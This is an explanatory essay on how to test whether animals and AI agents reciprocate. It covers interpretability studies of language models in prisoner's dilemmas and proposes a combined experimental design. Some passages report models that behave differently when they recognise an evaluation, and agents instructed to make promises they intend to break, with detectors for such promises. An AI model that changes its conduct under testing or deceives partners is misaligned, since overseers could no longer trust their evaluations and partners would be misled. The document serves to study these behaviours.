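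| Uses whichever earns more | Defects | Stays and defects | Leaves | Stays and cooperates |
| Leaves out of restlessness | Cooperates | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |

The fixed condition can't distinguish an unconditional cooperator from an agent that reciprocates only by leaving. The free condition separates them even at the lowest payment, because an agent that keeps cooperating with a defector earns nothing. We need the last column to rule out agents that would leave any partner, however that partner behaves.

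If leaving earns 4 points per round, an agent that wants only points should leave even a cooperative partner. An agent that stays may be repaying past help, but it may also dislike change or have failed to work out that leaving earns more. The experimenter can measure the influence of past help by comparing the agent's choices about two partners, one that helped it for ten rounds and one that didn't. The prompt says that a program will now play tit-for-tat on behalf of both partners, who will still collect the points, so the agent can expect the same play from either.

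The experimenter then raises the payment in small steps, using new copies each time, until half of them leave. Suppose half leave at 3.0 points when the partner was unhelpful and at 3.4 when it was helpful. The agent is giving up 0.4 points per round to stay with a partner that helped it, although that partner can offer no more than the other. If the difference disappears when the experimenter tells the agent that a random-number generator determined the earlier help, the agent was responding to the partner's choice to help.

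Most real agents will leave for another partner rather than a payment, and the available partners can change from hour to hour. *Bystanders, parcelling, and an absence of trust in the grooming interactions*, a study of wild chimpanzees, treats the animals nearby as a local market within the larger market of the whole group. An experimenter could create such a change by introducing a second partner halfway through a game. The second partner would offer exactly what the first offers, and the first would behave as before. If the agent then gives the first partner less, it is responding to supply, as the vervets seemed to. Other copies of the agent should keep playing without the second partner, to show whether the agent's help would have declined anyway.

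## Evidence from inside the agent

In the experiments described so far, researchers infer an agent's rule from its choices, but agents can follow the same rule through different mechanisms. A rat that feeds a helpful partner might be returning the favour automatically, acting on a good impression of the partner, or keeping count of what it owes. Biologists can rarely look inside an animal to find out. With an open language model, researchers can record all the internal activity that leads to a move and change that activity to see whether the move changes.

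### How an animal might keep track

Schweinfurth and Call distinguish four mechanisms that could make an animal's help depend on the help it receives. The third column shows what we would expect if a partner refused once after a long run of favours.

| Mechanism | What the animal remembers | After one refusal | Proposed example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-wired | Nothing | Help stops at once | Plants and the fungi on their roots |
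| Attitudinal | An impression from the last encounter | Help falls at the next meeting | Norway rats |
| Emotional | A feeling that builds up over many encounters | Little changes | Vampire bats |
| Calculated | How much each side gave, and when | Help falls by about what the partner owes | Adult humans with strangers or business partners |

A hard-wired response works only when the return is immediate. Schino and Aureli also suggest emotional bookkeeping, which can maintain an exchange for years. Berra (2014) suggests in *An evolutionary Ockham's razor to reciprocity* that this bookkeeping grew out of the hormonal system that bonds mothers to infants. Carter thinks sceptics were wrong to require calculation, which is hard even for people. In one experiment, people keeping track of ten partners made mistakes more than 20% of the time.

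Biologists mostly choose between these mechanisms by elimination. Rats adjust their help to a partner's need and to the quality of the food it gave them, which rules out a fixed response. They don't seem to form bonds, even after living together for a year and a half, and they don't match the amount they received. That leaves attitudes, if the list of candidates is complete. In the simulations in *Emotional Bookkeeping and High Partner Selectivity*, primates developed exchanges with particular partners when they had both features in the title, which shows that the mechanism could work but not that real primates use it.

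Hormones provide more direct evidence. Chimpanzees have more oxytocin in their urine after receiving grooming or food, as we would expect if favours strengthen bonds. But this doesn't show that oxytocin causes them to repay the favour.

The best animal evidence comes from an experiment by Keren Haroush and Ziv Williams, described by Harvard Medical School. They recorded 353 neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain, while pairs of rhesus monkeys played a prisoner's dilemma for juice. About half of the neurons responded to the task. In a third of those, activity varied with the partner's choice before the monkey could see it. Their activity predicted the choice as accurately as an algorithm that used the animals' earlier choices, so it may have reflected the history of play.

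When Haroush and Williams temporarily disrupted the region, the monkeys cooperated less, and reciprocal cooperation in particular fell. This is stronger evidence than a recording, because the game stayed the same and only the brain activity changed. The monkeys also reciprocated less with a computer or with a partner in another room. Ferrucci, Nougaret and colleagues (2021), in *Dedicated Representation of Others in the Macaque Frontal Cortex*, recommend comparisons with such non-social conditions, because a signal that seems to represent another animal's action may only reflect the monkey keeping still.

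### Reading and changing a language model's activity

A language model processes its prompt through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from those numbers, such as whether the partner cooperated. Steering means changing the numbers while the model runs, usually by adding a fixed pattern called a "direction". A successful probe shows that the numbers contain the information, and steering tests whether changing them changes the agent's choice.

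Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) used both methods in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. They first had copies of the same model play 50-round prisoner's dilemmas, with each answer limited to a single word. Llama 3 70B and two large Qwen2.5 models cooperated in every round. The much smaller Llama 3 8B nearly always defected. Mutual defection is the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own move.

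Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then gave the small model 50 pairs of prompts with invented histories of 5 to 24 rounds. In one prompt of each pair, both players had always defected, and in the other, the opponent had always cooperated. At every layer, a probe identified with 100% accuracy which history the model had read. They acknowledge that this was easy because the opponent made the same move throughout each history. The model still preferred to defect in all 100 prompts. The opponent's record was therefore present in the model's activity but didn't change its preferred move, although it may have changed how strong the preference was.

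Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also estimated which answer the model favoured after each layer when both players had always defected. It favoured defection for the first 24 of its 32 layers. The probability of cooperating then rose to 0.952, but the last layer reduced it to 0.393. They call the late rise a cooperative override. The two larger models they examined this way showed a similar rise but ended higher, at 0.821 for Llama 70B and 0.589 for Qwen 72B.

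Researchers tested whether they could control a small model's choice to cooperate by fixing its activity along one direction in a single layer. As they raised the value from −30 to +30, the probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0.000 to 0.925, and the model still wrote fluently. The direction clearly affects the choice, but when they repeated their search with new prompts, they found a different direction, and fixing the activity along that one had little effect.

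Steering can reliably make a model cooperate more without changing how much it reciprocates. Suppose a model cooperates 80% of the time after its partner cooperates and 40% after its partner defects. If steering raises these rates to 90% and 50%, the model cooperates more, but its partner's move still makes a difference of 40 percentage points. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos came closer to testing the response to a partner when they disabled the five components that attended most to the partner's past moves. This changed the probability of cooperating by only 0.041, compared with 0.220 when they disabled all 32 components of the same type in one layer. The partner's past moves may therefore have had little influence on the choice, or they may have influenced it through other components.

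The override also depends on wording. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos renamed the moves "Circle" and "Square", the late rise disappeared from the small model, and the three large models' cooperation fell from 100% to between 36% and 52%. The override may also be limited to older models, since most of the newer ones Kundu and colleagues tested defected in single rounds unless told that their partner was similar to them.

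In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiments, Llama 70B had the highest final probability of cooperating. But in the games where models reasoned before answering, it scored 0.00 on a scale from 0 (constant mutual defection) to 2 (constant mutual cooperation). This contradicts their claim that the final probabilities rank the models by how cooperatively they play in those games.

The internal measurement was also misleading about how Llama 70B treats a defector. It suggested that the model would probably cooperate after many rounds of mutual defection. But when Llama 70B played the small model and had to answer in one word, it cooperated in at most about three of the 50 rounds. The internal tests left out the usual chat formatting, which may explain some of the difference. Changing the partner showed that the large model's cooperation with its copies was conditional, which the measurement had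 missed.

### Generosity, forgiveness and expectations

Steering can also target broader traits. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, prompted Qwen 2.5-7B to answer the same moral dilemmas altruistically and selfishly, and used the average difference in its activity between the two as a direction for altruism. They then asked the model how much of $100 it would give to another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it.

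Steering a model with a forgiveness direction, made in the same way, shows the risk of judging an agent by what it writes. In a game where the partner had already betrayed the model's trust, another language model rated the steered model's answers as more forgiving. Yet the steered model trusted its partner with less money, often about $30, and described this as a careful way to rebuild confidence.

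Sun and Zhang also found that the direction for being altruistic was partly distinct from the direction for expecting altruism from others. This matters for reciprocity because an agent that cooperates to be repaid should give less when it expects less in return. But they measured only how steering the expectation changed the model's predictions about its partner. The next step would be to test whether this steering also changes how much the model gives.

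Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, compared Llama 3.1 8B's activity under a "generous" prompt and a "selfish" one to find the smaller components of activity behind giving. They combined these components into a steering direction and tested it in a trust game, where an investor sends money to a partner who can send some back. The model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% when steered towards generosity and 2.8% when steered away from it. Its answers to three reasoning puzzles hardly changed, so the steering wasn't simply raising or lowering every number the model gave.

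This is good evidence that the components affect giving, but an investor moves first and has no favour to repay. To study reciprocity, the researchers would have to steer the second player and check whether it still returns more after a generous investment than after a small one. Components related to strategy, such as self-interest and fairness, affected giving much more than components related to sentiment. This result is not evidence against emotional bookkeeping in language models, because the partner was an anonymous stranger with whom no bond could have formed.

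### Registering a partner without responding

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) traces where models fail between observing an opponent and choosing a move. In one set of games, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent that picked each action with a fixed probability. Probes trained to estimate that probability from the models' activity were more accurate than the estimates the models gave when asked.

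The models made poor use of this information. Always choosing the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned them more in about 95% of games. Llama achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play, and following the probe's estimate would have achieved 96.2% of the remaining improvement. Part of the problem was a bias towards whichever action was labelled A.

It may be too strong to call the probe's estimate the model's "belief". A simple predictor that used only the game history estimated the opponent's probabilities almost as well, so the probe may have been recovering little more than a count of past moves. But the information had some effect on the models' choices. When Sobotka and colleagues steered a model towards a different estimate, its play moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

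These games don't test reciprocity, because the opponents had no memory and couldn't respond to what the model did. But they do show that an agent that keeps cooperating with a defector may have registered the defections. The models that paid to prevent an impossible disaster showed a similar gap between their answers about payoffs and their play. Distinguishing between registering defections and responding to them helps predict what an agent will do elsewhere, because a model that only registers them might start responding after a small change to its prompt.

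Researchers have tried to close the gap by putting the information into words. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* describes a prompting method that improved coordination by asking a model to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. But Sobotka and colleagues found that adding the probe's estimate to the prompt changed the models' choices without consistently raising their payoffs. The gap is smaller in some newer models. In GPT-5.4 mini, it largely closed in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three.

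Sobotka and colleagues also found that, in Llama, the opponent's first and most recent moves were the easiest for a probe to learn to read, and the middle moves were the hardest. If the model's choices follow the same pattern, a partner could defect in the middle of a game and face little retaliation later. This possibility needs a separate test, because a move that is easy for a probe to read may have little influence on the model's choice.

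### Written reasoning

Unlike an animal, a language model can write out reasons before it acts, and writing them can change what it does. In the games between copies, Llama 3 70B cooperated in every round when it had to answer in one word, and almost never when it reasoned first. But the reasons it writes may not be the ones that determine its move.

*Byzantine Cheap Talk (2026)* found that honest agents stated one intention and chose the opposite in only 29 of 12,600 cases. This consistency is weak evidence that the agents' reasoning caused their choices, because a justification that a model made up to fit its choice would also match it.

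The agents' stated reasons also change with the incentives. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs (2026)*, about half of the agents' private reasoning concerned cooperation when the game had no known end. When the game had a fixed length, the agents reasoned backwards from the last round more often. A selfish reciprocator would do the same, but so would a model repeating ideas from its prompt. A researcher could test this by replacing a reason such as "my partner defected, so I will too" with a reason to forgive before the model chooses, then checking whether the move changes.

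Two other studies show how an agent's stated reasons can mislead. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation (2026)*, models explained their choices by citing a partner's reputation and probable regret, which sounds like careful reciprocity. But when the payoffs made cooperation the best choice whatever the partner did, the same models cooperated only about 60% of the time. *More Capable, Less Cooperative? (2026)* examined 8,807 private thoughts from agents that could help each other without giving anything up. OpenAI's o3 reasoned about withholding help in 39.3% of its thoughts. GPT-4.1 mini did so in only 0.3%, but its groups also did badly because it wasn't competent enough at the task.

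*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) compares written reasoning with internal activity. Gemma 3 12B played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas in which players could exchange messages and random errors reversed one move in ten. The researchers took 1,261 rounds in which agents instructed to deceive had promised to cooperate, and tested whether a classifier could distinguish the promises the agents meant to keep from those they meant to break.

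The researchers scored each classifier by how often it ranked a false promise above a sincere one, so guessing scores 0.50 and perfect detection 1.00. A classifier given the model's private reasoning scored 0.50, and one given its internal activity scored 1.00. However, only 25 of the promises were sincere. The researchers also recorded the activity just as the model was declaring its move, so the second classifier may have detected a choice the model had already made rather than a plan to betray its partner. Showing that the model had planned the betrayal would require detecting the plan while the model was still writing the promise.

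### When the model recognises a test

A model might also reciprocate only because it recognises that somebody is testing it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models (2026)* found internal signs of this recognition in six open models. The signs only partly matched what the models wrote, so a model that never mentions a test may still be reacting to one. Steering the models along the internal directions associated with this recognition changed their behaviour.

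Some apparent recognition of tests is only a response to format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability (2026)*, models' apparent ability to tell tests from real conversations largely disappeared when the researchers swapped the two formats, although internal probes could still distinguish tests from conversations fairly well. Steering one model changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points. That model behaved more safely when steered towards "deployment" and less safely when steered towards "evaluation", so we can't assume that a model will always behave more safely when it recognises a test.

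Those results come from safety tests and chat transcripts. The closest evidence from games is about recognising the game. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed the name "Prisoner's Dilemma" and presented the same payoffs as a neutral task, with the moves still labelled "Cooperate" and "Defect". The small Llama's cooperation rose from 2% to an average of 51%, and to 100% when it always gave its most probable answer. The internal pattern they had identified as the override hardly changed, so anyone relying on that pattern would have missed the large change in behaviour.

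### Steering the partner's record

A test of reciprocity inside the model would have to change its internal representation of what its partner did, rather than its general willingness to cooperate. A researcher could train a probe on histories in which the partner's last move is unrelated to the model's own, then steer the model towards "partner defected" while the prompt still shows that the partner cooperated.

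Suppose a real defection reduces the model's cooperation from 90% to 30%, and steering reduces it from 90% to 50%. If random changes of the same size have no effect, the steered direction can produce about two thirds of the normal response. Repeating the test with the history of another agent's partner would show whether the model responds only to its own partner's defections.

Steering could distinguish two agents that have always cooperated, since one might stop cooperating when steered towards "partner defected" while the other continues. The researcher would still need to confirm the difference by having a partner actually defect, because steering can put a model into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. In Sun and Zhang's experiments, strong steering made Qwen's stated reasons conflict with its choices and sometimes made it switch between English and Chinese.

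Researchers outside the companies usually can't run such tests on the leading commercial models because they can't access the models' internal activity. Even with full access, they would need to observe behaviour to establish reciprocity, because a model whose activity contains a perfect record of every favour it received isn't reciprocating if it would give the same help without those favours.

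## A combined test for reciprocity in AI agents

None of the experiments described so far used every control on the same agent, so each leaves open some explanation of the agent's cooperation. The test proposed here would combine the controls in seven steps. Nobody has run it, and the results in its worked examples are invented.

### The task

Tewolde imagines a platform where AI agents from different companies buy services from each other and share resources. Suppose two companies on such a platform each let an agent manage their computers. In every round, each company has a quiet hour while the other is busy. That hour of computing time is worth $1 to its owner and $3 to the other company. Each agent decides whether to lend its company's quiet hour or keep it, without knowing the other's decision. If both lend, each company gains $3, and if both keep, each gains $1. If only one lends, its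 company gets nothing and the other gets $4. This is a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs Gao and Raffo used.

The agent under test has the instructions and memory it would have at work. Its partner is a program that plays tit-for-tat unless a step of the test requires something else. The prompt says that the game will last at least ten rounds and that the platform will announce the last round when it starts. If round 11 starts without an announcement, the agent can infer that there will be a round 12. Lending in round 11 then costs its company $1 and brings in $3 from a tit-for-tat partner in round 12.

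The platform shouldn't offer contracts, because an agent that is paid to lend may not be responding to its partner's help. In the comparison that Tewolde describes, agents that could agree on payments tied to their moves reached an average score of 0.801, well above that of agents that had only repeated play.

The prompt should state the agent's goal in the same words in every condition. Jung and colleagues found that a brief reminder to maximise the total payoff across rounds made several reasoning models cooperate more conditionally. Gao and Raffo told their models that they were human decision-makers with a limited ability to work out the best strategy. This suited their aim of imitating people but would be misleading in this test. They also discarded invalid answers and asked again. The experimenter should count them instead, because an agent might decline to answer more often after a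 defection.

### The seven steps

Four simple agents are useful to keep in mind: an unconditional cooperator, a pattern copier, a partner controller and a partner chooser. The pattern copier repeats the other side's last recorded action, no matter who or what caused it. The partner controller lends in order to be repaid, and excuses refusals that its partner didn't choose. The partner chooser lends to any partner it can't leave. Real agents will probably be mixtures of these.

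The test begins with ten baseline rounds in which the partner lends. All four agents lend too, so this step can't distinguish them. But lending costs the agent's company $1, so a by-product benefit is an unlikely explanation. Separate copies of the agent should answer questions about the payoffs, to rule out a misunderstanding. If an agent hardly ever lends, its lending can't fall much further, so the experimenter should start with a partner that refuses and check whether the agent lends more once the partner starts lending.

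The experimenter saves the agent's state after its tenth decision, before the agent learns what its partner did in that round. Copies of the agent then continue from that state under different conditions, and the experimenter records what each copy does in round 11.

To force a defection, the experimenter has the partner refuse to lend in round 10 for some copies and lend as usual for others. If the refused copies then lend less often than the others, the agent isn't an unconditional cooperator. If they lend just as often, the agent might still be a partner chooser with no way to leave, or it might forgive a single refusal. Further copies should therefore face five refusals in a row.

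In the next step, a platform program imposes the same outcomes. These copies read that the program decided at random whether the partner's hour would be transferred in round 10, and that the partner will make its own decisions again from round 11. This yoked control leaves the prospect of repayment unchanged. An agent that lends as rarely after an imposed refusal as after a chosen one is reacting to the outcome. A pattern copier would do this, but so would tit-for-tat, which copies the move whatever its cause, so an agent can fail this step and still reciprocate.

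Replacing the partner shows whether the agent's reaction carries over to somebody else. Some copies of the agent get a new partner after the old one refused to lend, and others get one after the old one lent. The new partner has no record and can't see the agent's, so the agent has no reputation to protect. The test compares the two groups of newcomers because an agent may be more cooperative with anyone at the start. A partner controller lends to both groups equally. If the agent lends to 85% of newcomers after help and 75% after a refusal, it has become a little less cooperative in general. Economists paired pricing algorithms with strangers to see whether cooperation would survive, whereas this test checks whether a response to defection does.

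An agent might also lend because it values its partner's gains. *How to identify trust and reciprocity* (Cox, 2004) used three games to separate such motives in people. In one of them, according to EconPort, an online library on experimental economics, the player who receives money can't return any, so the other player can't be sending it to earn a return. The equivalent here is a partner that lent in round 10 but whose spare computers then break down for the rest of the game. It can still use borrowed time. A partner controller stops lending, while an agent that lends for its partner's sake continues. Other copies of the agent should read that the breakdown will last only one round. If they stop lending too, the agent may be reacting to the news of a fault rather than to losing the chance of repayment.

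In the final-round test, the platform announces that round 11 is the last. The experimenter tests copies of the agent whose partner has just lent and copies whose partner has just refused to lend. Comparing the two distinguishes habit, repayment of past help and hope of a return, as described earlier. Some copies should instead read an announcement that doesn't affect the payoffs, such as that round 11 is the last before the platform changes its invoice format. This shows whether the word "last" alone changes the agent's behaviour.

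Finally, after round 10 the agent can switch without penalty to another partner with the same computers and no record. The experimenter compares how often it leaves after a refusal with how often it leaves after help. If an agent stays with a partner that refused, a lack of alternatives can't be the reason. The experimenter could also offer a fixed payment for leaving, as in the outside-option design described earlier, to measure how much the agent would give up to stay.

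The table shows what each simple agent would do in round 11.

| Step | Rival explanation it tests | Unconditional cooperator | Pattern copier | Partner controller | Partner chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline play | By-product benefit or misunderstanding | Lends | Lends | Lends | Lends |
| Partner chooses to refuse | Unconditional cooperation | Lends | Keeps | Keeps | Lends |
| Machine imposes the refusal | Reaction to the outcome alone | Lends | Keeps | Lends | Lends |
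| New partner after a refusal | General loss of cooperativeness | Lends | Keeps | Lends | Lends |
| Partner can never repay | Concern for the partner | Lends | Lends | Keeps | Lends |
| Final round, partner has lent | Habit | Lends | Lends | Keeps | Lends |
| Free choice after a refusal | Lack of alternatives | Stays and lends | Stays and keeps | Stays and keeps | Leaves |

Tit-for-tat would look exactly like the pattern copier except with a new partner, to which it would lend.

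### How much depends on the partner's choice

The comparison between chosen and imposed moves is the centre of the test. Suppose an agent lends at these rates in round 11:

| What happened in round 10 | Partner chose | Machine imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's hour arrived | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Partner's hour didn't arrive | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Difference | 0.45 | 0.25 |

A refusal lowers lending by 0.45 when the partner chose it and by 0.25 when a machine imposed it. The difference of 0.20 is the effect of the partner's choice. The other 0.25 needs a different explanation, such as the lost money or a tendency to copy the last entry in the record.

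The lending rate is 0.15 higher after an imposed refusal than after a chosen one, but the prompts about imposed moves also mention a machine, which might itself change how willing the agent is to lend. After help, the rate is 0.05 lower when the prompt mentions the machine. Subtracting this difference of −0.05 from the 0.15 corrects for the mention, assuming it has the same effect after a refusal. Without the mention, the rate after an imposed refusal would then be 0.60 instead of 0.55, which is 0.20 above the rate after a chosen refusal.

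*Testing theories of fairness* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2008) made a similar comparison with people. Two players each had 12 points. Player A could give player B up to 6 points, which the experimenters tripled, or take up to 6 from B. B could then send points back, or spend points to reduce A's total by three times as much. In one condition A chose the move, and in the other the experimenter rolled dice in front of B to set it. B players rewarded and punished A less when the dice set the move, but they didn't stop altogether. In that condition, 30% of them behaved entirely selfishly, neither rewarding nor punishing A, compared with none when A chose.

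Falk and colleagues set the odds of the dice to match players' choices in an earlier experiment, and showed B the same odds in both conditions. Otherwise B might have been angry about unfair dice, or might have expected better treatment from a person. In the computing task, the experimenter could make half the partners refuse in round 10, set the machine to block half the transfers, and tell every copy about these odds in advance.

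They also designed their game so that rewarding A didn't increase the players' total income, because some people will pay to make the total larger. In the computing task, lending does increase the total, since it turns an hour worth $1 into one worth $3. An agent that lends whenever this creates value might already lend so often that reciprocity could hardly increase its lending. In some games, round 11 should therefore offer the agent a plain transfer instead, in which its partner gains one dollar for each dollar the agent gives up.

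People in the study stated in advance how they would respond to each of A's 13 possible moves. Falk and colleagues mention a referee's concern that this method could exaggerate the effect of intentions, because people might not react emotionally to a dice roll until they had experienced it. Testing copies of an AI agent avoids this problem, because each copy can experience a different outcome.

### How many games the test needs

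Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a fall in lending from 0.80 to 0.65. The usual standards are an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of independent games needed in each condition is approximately:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.35] / (0.80 − 0.65)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% standard. The result is just over 135, so each condition needs 136 games.

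Estimating the effect of choice takes more games because the estimate combines four uncertain rates. With the rates in the example, detecting an effect of 0.20 would take about 152 games in each of the four conditions. With 136 games per condition, the 95% confidence interval around an estimate of 0.20 would run from about 0.05 to 0.35. Detecting an effect half as large would take about four times as many games.

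Playing more games is more informative than playing more rounds per game, because rounds within a game tend to resemble each other. Suppose 100 games of ten rounds each produce 1,000 decisions, and two decisions from the same game have a correlation of 0.5. Dividing the number of decisions by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5 shows that they provide only about as much information as 182 independent decisions. If the correlation stayed at 0.5, adding more rounds to these games could never raise that number above 200, or two per game.

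Gao and Raffo ran a single game of a hundred rounds in each condition. At the same correlation, those rounds would give about as much information as two independent decisions. Jung and colleagues played 50 games of 30 rounds in each setting, equivalent to about 97 independent decisions at that correlation. That is enough to detect the large differences they found in some models, but too few to detect a fall from 0.80 to 0.65 reliably. The true correlation will vary between agents, so the experimenter should estimate it in a pilot study.

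The test proposed here avoids most of this problem by using one decision per copy. But if all the copies get the same prompt, even a thousand would show only how the agent responds to that prompt. The experimenter should spread the games over at least eight wordings of the prompt and report how much the results vary between them.

### Findings by degree

Four separate findings are more useful than a single verdict of "reciprocates" or "doesn't reciprocate", which would hide most of what the test can measure. The last two columns show results for the example agent and tit-for-tat, on a scale where 1 is a change from always lending to never lending.

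| Finding | How to measure it | Example agent | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | Fall in lending after a chosen refusal, compared with chosen help | 0.45 | 1 |
| Partner-specific | Part of that fall that doesn't carry over to a new partner | 0.35 | 1 |
| Choice-sensitive | Part of that fall that disappears when a machine imposes the moves | 0.20 | 0 |
| Incentive-sensitive | Fall in lending when nobody can repay it | 0.30 | 0 |

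The 0.35 is the agent's drop of 0.45 with its own partner minus the drop of 0.10 that carried over to newcomers. The 0.30 comes from assuming that, after help, the agent lends 55% of the time in a final round instead of 85%. For an agent that chooses its partners, the experimenter would calculate the first three findings from how often it leaves them.

An agent that responds to help is reciprocating in the broad sense. If the response is also partner-specific, the reciprocity is direct, while a response that carries over fully to strangers suggests generalised reciprocity. The remaining findings help predict how the agent will act in new situations. A choice-sensitive agent should make allowances for a supplier whose server has crashed, and an incentive-sensitive agent may stop helping near the end of a contract.

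An agent can respond to its partner without reciprocating. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compared people and language-model agents as they chose between safer and riskier options, first alone and then with a partner. The agents moved towards their partner's preferences. A reciprocal player should also move further when its partner has just moved towards it. People did this, with an estimated effect of −0.147. The agents' estimate was −0.016, with a standard error of 0.010, which isn't clearly different from zero.

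The agents may still have had some reciprocity, because the 95% confidence interval extends to about −0.036, an effect about a quarter as large as the human one. Negative findings in the proposed test should also be reported with a confidence interval. With 136 games per condition, an agent observed to lend 80% of the time after both help and refusal could still have a true difference of almost 10 percentage points between the two.

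The experimenter should choose the comparisons before running the test. If an agent had none of the four properties, four independent tests at the 5% level would still give at least one false positive about 19% of the time.

### Melting Pot and Concordia as hosts

Much of the test could be run in two existing research tools. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 50 simulated environments in which agents trained by reinforcement learning meet partners they never encountered in training. In its two-player prisoner's dilemma, players walk around a map and collect green resources to cooperate or red ones to defect. They interact when one fires a beam at the other. A player starts with one resource of each colour, so collecting four more green ones makes its move count as five-sixths cooperation.

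The researchers have already trained partners that play tit-for-tat, defect occasionally by mistake, or cooperate for a while and then defect. The combined test could use these partners for baseline play and the forced defection. Games last at least 1,000 time steps, usually with more than 50 interactions, and then have a one-in-ten chance of ending after every further 100 steps. Because the ending is random, the final-round step would need a visible countdown.

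Imposed moves are harder to add because these agents can't read an explanation. They would have to learn in training that a signal, such as a light, means a machine has chosen their partner's resources. To make a partner unable to repay, the experimenter could fence it off from the green resources.

Melting Pot also has an eight-player version, in which players can choose whom to interact with. But a defector can fire its beam at an agent that is trying to avoid it, so the choice isn't entirely free. Agents would also need to recognise individuals, which they can't do in one of the other eight-player games because all the players look the same.

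Melting Pot's usual score is the average reward of the agents under test, which doesn't measure reciprocity. Agapiou and colleagues note that the best strategy against a partner that typically cooperates is to defect every time. An exploiter can therefore outscore a reciprocator. The experimenter should instead analyse what each player was carrying at every interaction.

Concordia is better suited to language models. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe a 2024 contest in which 25 teams entered agents that act by writing what they want to do. A program called the Game Master then decides what happens, so an experimenter can easily impose a move. For example, when the partner tries to lend its hour, the Game Master can report that a fault stopped the transfer. One of the five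 environments already includes a prisoner's dilemma, and some of the organisers' background players cooperate conditionally.

The contest would need some changes. Players talk before they decide, so an agent might start lending again because its partner apologised. The experimenter should remove the conversation or use the same messages in every condition. A language model assigned the scores, but the test needs payoffs fixed in code. All the teams also had to build their agents around the same small model, Gemma 2 9B. This made the contest fairer, but a contest with the same rule would compare the agents' memory and other added code rather than different models.

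Contest agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required them to discourage antisocial behaviour. An agent might fail at this because it doesn't respond to a bad partner, responds too late, or punishes the wrong player. The forced-defection and replaced-partner steps would help find out which. Smith and colleagues also report that several teams' agents did much better in practice scenarios than in the final evaluation, possibly because the teams had tailored them to the practice ones. Anyone who runs the proposed test as a contest should therefore keep the wordings secret until the end.

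### Deception and cost

The easiest way to run the test would involve lying to the agent. The prompt could describe a script as another company's agent, call a forced refusal a choice, and invent a broken computer. Falk and colleagues criticised an earlier experiment in which the experimenters made all the offers but participants thought they came from other players. Some participants may have noticed the deception, and language models might too. An agent that doubts the prompt may not respond to the difference between a choice and an accident.

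Most of the lies are avoidable. The experimenter can truthfully tell the agent that the partner is a program following rules set by its owner, although the agent may then see the partner's moves as less of a choice. It is better to use a real language model as the partner, instructed to make its own decision, and to select games in which it refused. But the agent's earlier moves may have provoked some of those refusals, so the experimenter should match games with the same moves up to that point. The machine can make a real random draw, and the simulation can really disable the partner's computers. Unless the prompt announced a final round, it implied that play would continue, so each copy should also play at least one more round after the decision that counts.

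With the comparisons described above, the test has 13 conditions and needs about 1,800 copies, not counting the extra games with repeated refusals or plain transfers. If every copy played the whole game from the beginning, the agent would make about 22,000 decisions. Sharing the ten baseline rounds among copies reduces this to about 5,000. If each decision uses 2,000 tokens (the pieces of text that companies charge for) at $10 per million, the total is about $100. A model that reasons at length could cost many times more. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* page, contestants received $33,000 in computing support, so a contest of that size could afford the test.

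Melting Pot would take more compute to use because the agents need training first. Agapiou and colleagues trained each agent for a billion steps. On a live platform, refusals would cost real money, since each time a company would keep an hour worth $1 to it that would have been worth $3 to its partner.
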